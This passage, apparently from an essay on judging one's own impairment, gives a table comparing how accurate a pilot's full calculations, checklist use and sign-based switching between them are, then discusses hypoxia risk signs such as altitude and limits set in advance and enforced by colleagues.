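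The next table shows how much a warning sign helps in the checklist example. A weak sign appears 20% of the time when the pilot is impaired, and a strong one 80% of the time. Each appears 10% of the time when she is sound. She uses the checklist if the sign appears and the full calculation if it doesn't.

| Right answers overall | Impaired 10% of the time | Impaired 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
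| Always the full calculation | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Always the checklist | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| Switch on a weak sign | 93.2% | 85.8% |
| Switch on a strong sign | 95.9% | 92.6% |
| Always know which state she is in | 97.6% | 95.5% |

If feeling unwell is only a weak sign of impairment, it hardly helps a pilot who is rarely impaired. A pilot who is often impaired would do better to ignore how she feels and always use the checklist, because feeling fine is poor evidence that she is not impaired.

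A pilot can judge her risk of hypoxia better by a sign that doesn't depend on how she feels, such as altitude. AOPA, an American pilots' association, calls altitude the most obvious risk factor for hypoxia. It also advises pilots to watch for symptoms in others in the cockpit, because the pilot may be the next to develop them. A doctor could similarly switch to a checklist after a set number of hours awake. In either case, it is safest to set the limit beforehand, on the ground or while rested, and to have a colleague enforce it, because an impaired person may feel sure that the limit doesn't apply to them.
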